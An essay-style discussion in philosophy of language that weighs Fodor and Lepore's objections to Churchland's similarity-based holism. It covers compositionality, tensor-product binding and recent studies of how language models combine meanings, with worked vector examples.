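A holist can reject the first premise by saying that Ann's concept DEAD can be similar to Ben's without either concept applying to people who are nearly dead. Ann may associate death with heaven and Ben may associate it with organ donation, while both apply the word to exactly the same people. Fodor and Lepore come close to granting this in a footnote, where they say they know of no similarity theory that makes a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, a matter of degree. They also give a good reason not to measure the similarity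 of extensions by overlap, since male and female college seniors are similar groups with no members in common.

But if extensions are exact, something has to determine them. Suppose each person's own concept does. If Ann counts patients as dead when their brains have permanently stopped working, and Ben counts them as dead only when their hearts have stopped, they will agree about almost everyone. But for some patients on ventilators, "he is dead" will be true in Ann's sense and false in Ben's.

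A two-factor theory can avoid this result by letting causes fix the same extension for both of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can also explain what it is to share a belief. Ann and Ben share the belief that cats are mammals if their beliefs have the same truth conditions, even if their concepts of a mammal differ a little. The similarity between concepts can then depend on shared beliefs without circularity. However, the shared truth conditions come from reference, which Churchland's geometry doesn't supply.

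In *Mental content, holism and communication*, Pollock defends a holism on which content depends only on what is inside a person's head, and argues that such a theory can still assign the same extensions and truth conditions as its rivals. This would give Churchland exact truth conditions without a second factor, but it is hard to reconcile with the animals whose states for heat and sound had the same arrangement. A holist could distinguish those states by the perceptual representations connected with them, but would then have to explain what makes one of those representations about heat.

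### Wanting a diamond

Fodor and Lepore's pattern for explaining actions, which they label S4, goes roughly as follows. If someone wants a certain outcome, thinks it won't come about without some further event, and thinks she can bring that event about, then she will try to, other things being equal. Someone who wants a diamond, and believes she won't have one unless she goes to the jeweller's, will therefore try to go there. They argue that the pattern needs sameness of content:

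1. The pattern explains an action only if the desire and the belief concern the same outcome.
2. A fake diamond is similar to a diamond, because its manufacturer makes sure that it is.
3. If similar outcomes were enough, someone who wanted a diamond, and believed she could get a fake one only at a market stall, would try to go to the stall.
4. People who want diamonds generally don't do this.

The example depends on the fact that things are similar only in some respect, and the respect can matter a great deal. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without a tiger, but part of a mind's function is to tell them apart.

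The holist's best reply is that she needs similarity only for comparing different people. Ann's desire for a diamond and her belief about how to get one can contain exactly the same concept, so the pattern applies to her as it stands. It also applies to Ben, whose concept is slightly different. A psychologist who says that both want a diamond is describing at least one of them approximately. The description will mislead the psychologist only where their concepts lead to different choices, for instance if Ann would accept a laboratory-grown stone and Ben wouldn't.

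Churchland's theory doesn't imply that people want similar things equally, either. In the sonar network, two nearby activation vectors can produce opposite answers if a boundary runs between them. Similarly, the vectors for real and fake diamonds could be close together and still lead to very different behaviour. But to predict that behaviour, Churchland would need to know where the boundaries are as well as how far apart the vectors are.

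As an eliminative materialist, Churchland is ready to give up beliefs and desires, so he could also deny that a theory of meaning has to support explanations that rely on them. Fodor and Lepore expected him to go further and dismiss their whole list of problems as belonging to an outdated theory. They replied that this would be buying "a pig in a poke", since nobody could yet say which new problems his theory would solve. A science without beliefs would also still have much to explain. If Ann tells Ben that a bridge is closed and he takes another road, it would have to explain how her words put him into a state that concerns the same bridge.

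### From words to phrases

People understand "brown dog" partly because "brown" means the same there as in "brown cat", and "dog" means the same as in "green dog". Fodor and Lepore take this independence from context to be essential to composition. They express it in a principle they call S2, and then replace sameness with similarity to get S3. In slightly different words, the two principles are:

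- **S2:** When one expression occurs inside another, whatever belongs to the meaning of the smaller one also belongs to the meaning of the larger one.
- **S3:** When one expression occurs inside another, whatever resembles part of the smaller one's meaning also resembles part of the larger one's.

They accept S2 but call S3 "surely false". In their example, the meaning of the word "cat" resembles part of the meaning of the sentence "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence's meaning also resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet nothing in the meaning of the sentence about the explosion resembles the meaning of "cat".

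This example doesn't refute S3, because S3 concerns expressions that occur inside other expressions, and the sentence about the leopard doesn't occur inside the sentence about the explosion. S3 follows from S2. If "cat" resembles "leopard", and the meaning of "leopard" is part of the meaning of every sentence that contains the word, then "cat" resembles part of the meaning of each of those sentences.

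The example works better against a holist who gives up S2 and says that a word contributes to each sentence only something similar to what it means elsewhere. Contextual embeddings are like this, because a language model changes a word's vector depending on the surrounding text. Such a holist has to argue that "cat" resembles "leopard", that "leopard" resembles its contribution to a particular sentence, and that "cat" therefore resembles that contribution. The example shows that this kind of inference can fail.

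Fodor and Lepore's chain fails because the respect of similarity changes halfway, from being feline to being dangerous. In one fixed space, it can't change. Suppose that the first axis stands for being feline and the second for being dangerous, with cats at (9, 1), leopards at (9, 8) and explosions at (0, 9). The distances are:

- cat to leopard: 7.0
- leopard to explosion: 9.1
- cat to explosion: 12.0

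Cats and leopards coincide in a space whose only axis measures how feline something is, and leopards and explosions are close in one whose only axis measures danger. In a space with both axes, neither pair is close.

Small steps in a fixed space can still add up to a large distance, but the total distance is never more than the sum of the steps. This suggests a weaker guarantee than S2. Neither side proposed it, so the following argument is only a sketch of what a defender of Churchland could say.

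Suppose that two people's concepts lie in the same space, that both people combine concepts by the same rule, and that combining never multiplies a distance by more than some number L. If their concepts of a dog are a distance e apart and they agree about "brown", their meanings for "brown dog" are at most Le apart. After n steps of combining, the distance is at most Lⁿe. For e = 0.1 and five steps, this gives:

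| L | Greatest possible distance after five steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 |

If L is 1, one small difference stays small in a sentence of any length. If L is 2, it can become 32 times as large after five steps, and differences over other words can increase it further. A value below 1 also causes a problem, because combining then shrinks the differences that ought to matter. With L at 0.5, replacing "dog" with "wolf" five steps down would change the meaning of the whole by at most a thirty-second of the distance between the two words.

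Sameness has a clear advantage here, because if e is 0, Lⁿe is 0 however long the sentence is. The weaker guarantee for similar meanings doesn't extend to truth, since two meanings can be extremely close and still differ in truth value, as they did for the patient on a ventilator. Nobody knows what L is for human speakers. The guarantee also assumes a shared space and rule, so someone has to match two people's spaces before it applies to them.

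Inferential roles raise a different problem, because a phrase can support an inference that neither of its words supports, as "brown cow" supported the inference to "dangerous". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, we can usually infer from "it is a pet fish" that it weighs less than three ounces, but not from "it is a pet" or "it is a fish" alone.

Block replies that a holist counts every inference. The role of "pet" therefore includes the inference from "it is a pet" to "if it is a fish, it weighs less than three ounces", and combining this with "fish" gives the right result. Leaving that inference out would assume that some inferences don't count, which the holist denies. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes composition less useful for explaining how people understand new phrases from familiar words, because Block puts the information about the phrase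 into one of the words beforehand.

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives up strict composition. He holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of simpler expressions in general, including ones that aren't its parts, and he thinks this is enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences. The encyclopedia also reports a more practical argument for atomism from Jason Stanley, who points out that theories that pair "dog" with the set of dogs have explained far more about how sentences get their meanings than holist theories have.

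### Binding words to roles

We need a rule for combining vectors before we can judge how well the rule preserves similarity. The simplest rule is addition, but it ignores order. If HOUSE is (1, 2) and BOAT is (3, 1), then "house boat" and "boat house" are both (4, 3), although a house boat is a boat and a boat house is a building.

In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky solves this by giving each role in a phrase its own vector. To bind a word to its role, we multiply every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives their tensor product. We then add the tensor products for all the words in the phrase.

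In "house boat", "boat" is the head, which names the kind of thing, and "house" is the modifier. Suppose that the modifier role is (1, 1) and the head role is (1, −1):

| | "house boat" | "boat house" |
|---|---|---|
| HOUSE bound to its role | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| BOAT bound to its role | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two phrases now have different vectors, and we can recover the words from them. To find the head of "house boat", we subtract the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third, which gives (6, 2), and then divide by 2 to get (3, 1), or BOAT. Adding the same pairs of entries gives (2, 4), and half of that is (1, 2), or HOUSE.

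Each word can be recovered exactly as long as no role's vector is a combination of the others. With more roles than this allows, the words interfere with one another, but recovery gets worse gradually instead of failing at a fixed limit. Phrases can also serve as parts of larger phrases, although repeated binding gives the vectors many more dimensions.

Tensor products also give a definite value for L. If another person's BOAT is at (3, 1.1), it is 0.1 from the original, and her vector for "house boat" is 0.14 from the original. The distance has grown by a factor of 1.4, the length of the head role's vector. If every role's vector has a length of 1, L is also 1, so binding by itself doesn't enlarge a difference between two people's concepts.

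Smolensky (1990) explains in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that the method began as a reply to Fodor. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that connectionist networks could not adequately represent structured thoughts. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product aren't really present in it. A written sentence contains its words, which can affect a reader, but (4, −2, 3, 1) doesn't contain (3, 1) in that way. This is a reasonable worry about what causes a network's behaviour, and experiments can test it by changing one word's contribution and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

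Another limitation of the method is that it captures the structure of a phrase, which is only part of its meaning. The vector for "house boat" records which word has which role, but not that people live on houseboats.

### How well language models combine meanings

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that training produces something very like tensor products in today's language models, although nobody builds them in. They fitted a tensor-product formula to a network's activation vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

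They began with small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters. For each of twelve combinations of task and network design, the formula preserved at least 97 per cent of the correct answers on average. It had to describe each letter's position counting from both ends of the list. A version that recorded only which letters were present did badly.

McCoy and colleagues then studied the vector that each of seven language models produced for the full stop after a sentence. A separate network could reconstruct simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from this vector, and it did equally well when the formula supplied the vector. With more complicated sentences, it usually got every word right in more than half of them.

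For those complicated sentences, a formula that recorded word order worked much better than one that recorded grammatical roles. This matters for Fodor and Lepore's question because "the spy helped the poet" and "the poet was helped by the spy" mean nearly the same thing but have different word orders. The full stop's vector seems to store mainly the sentence's wording rather than its meaning.

The experiments on behaviour are more relevant to meaning. McCoy and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b six tasks that depend on structure. One was to turn sentences such as "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener" into the passive. Hardly any such sentences can have appeared in the model's training text. The model's own accuracy was:

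- 76 per cent on syllogisms
- 94 per cent on turning sentences into the passive
- over 96 per cent on arithmetic, predicting the output of short programs, changing tenses and forming questions

When the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the input with vectors from the formula, the model's behaviour changed little. They could also move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, since changing the role of one part had the effect we would expect if the part were really there.

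Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested what follows from combining an adjective with a noun, which is closer to meaning. They gave twelve models three kinds of question:

| What the model had to recognise | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief | 12.6 | 78.5 |
| A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal | 33.3 | 42.7 |
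| A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't | 45.2 | 95.6 |

The scores are out of 100. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other two rows use a measure that also accounts for the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often did worse. For example, instruction training reduced one Llama 2 model's score on the first kind of question from 78 to 18.

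Even some of the better scores are doubtful. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first kind of question, which suggests each gave the same answer every time. On the second kind, five models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer when half the correct answers are yes and half are no. These were also small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

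Dhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier, given the models' activation vectors, did better than chance at telling which inferences were valid. The models therefore contained relevant information that they often failed to use in their answers. A holist can't conclude from well-arranged vectors alone that a model will draw the right inferences.

Training also affects how well models handle unfamiliar combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that models trained to imitate correct answers relied too much on combinations that were frequent in training. Models rewarded for their final answers did better on new combinations. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) measured how far a model's way of combining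 hidden states departs from the rules for combining words. In controlled experiments with added noise, this measure accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. So a network can have some degree of composition without having the exact and universal kind that Fodor and Lepore call non-negotiable.

### Translating an unlimited language

Translation looks like the best case for similarity, since translators often have to accept an approximate equivalent. Errors also accumulate when someone translates a translation, just as similarity can fade along a chain. But Fodor and Lepore argue that translation depends on composition:

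1. A language has infinitely many sentences, but a translator can know only finitely many rules.
2. So she must match a finite stock of words and then build up translations of whole sentences.
3. This works only if the relation that holds between the words survives the building up.
4. Sameness of meaning survives it, but similarity generally doesn't.

The fourth step relies on S3, so the reply about L applies here too. If L is greater than 1, the difference in meaning has no upper limit across all possible sentences, but the difference may still be small for sentences of ordinary length. Human translators work on sentences that people actually write, so failing on a sentence with a million clauses would do little harm.

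The second step doesn't hold for all translation. The simplified version of vec2vec turned one model's vectors into another's with a single linear transformation, a finite table of numbers that applies to any vector, including those for passages nobody has written yet. It doesn't have to match words. But each model must first produce a suitable vector for a new passage, and it does that from the passage's words. So Fodor and Lepore are right that translating an unlimited language requires some form of composition in both languages, even if the translator doesn't work word by word.

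### How similar is enough

If communication requires only similar meanings rather than shared ones, critics can ask how similar they must be. Grindrod and colleagues give two answers. One is that there may be no threshold, because communication succeeds by degrees. They imagine a cook who asks a guest whether he likes peas. He says yes, and she serves marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. The two understood "peas" slightly differently, but the difference mattered only when the food arrived. On this view, every conversation involves some mismatch, and people call it a failure when they notice it.

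But the exchange would have failed even if no one had noticed. If the guest had gone home before dinner, he and the cook would have misunderstood each other just as much. A defender of the view should therefore say that how well an exchange succeeds depends on how similar the meanings are, and that complaints are only evidence of how well it succeeded.

The other answer is that a threshold may exist but only experience can reveal it. Researchers would have to watch conversations and record when people complain of a misunderstanding. Grindrod and colleagues compare this with John Haugeland's suggestion that we show a strange object plays chess by letting sceptics play against it. Complaints would miss the misunderstandings that nobody notices, so a better test would be to have both people act on what they understood. For example, the cook and the guest could each sort twenty vegetables into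 peas and other things, and researchers could count how often they agreed.

Any threshold of similarity would probably vary with what people are doing. A pharmacist and a patient need to agree more closely about "one dose" than two neighbours need to agree about "nice weather". This doesn't seem a serious problem for holism, since carpenters and watchmakers also need to measure length with different degrees of precision, and that doesn't make length unreal. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) similarly accepts that holism has Fodor and Lepore's problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

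The peas example causes trouble for the earlier reply about truth conditions. If "peas" includes marrowfat peas for the cook but not for the guest, the word has two extensions, and "I like peas" is true in his sense and false in hers. A holist who wants exact, shared extensions has to say that both were talking about the same vegetables and that the guest forgot about one kind. Grindrod and colleagues note that two people's meanings could also differ in their associations while having the same extension. Such a difference is easier to reconcile with shared truth conditions.

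Pollock argues that similarity explains communication better than shared content does. On many theories that connect content with the outside world, someone can share a content while barely understanding it. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" referred to elms. If a forester told someone like him that the elm in the garden was diseased, the two would share a content, but the hearer wouldn't know which tree to cut down. Pollock thinks that on such theories, either the match between speaker and hearer is irrelevant to success, or the theory is wrong about which conversations succeed. On Pollock's view, content and understanding go together, so communication is poor when the hearer's concept is very different from the speaker's.

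This seems right about the person with the saw, but he could still phone a tree surgeon and repeat the forester's words. The surgeon would learn that the elm was diseased, even though the person who passed on the message understood little of it. If the message depended only on similarity, its meaning could change a little each time someone passed it on. If each change were at most 0.1, the meaning could be as much as 2 away from the original after twenty people. Shared reference would keep the message about the elm.
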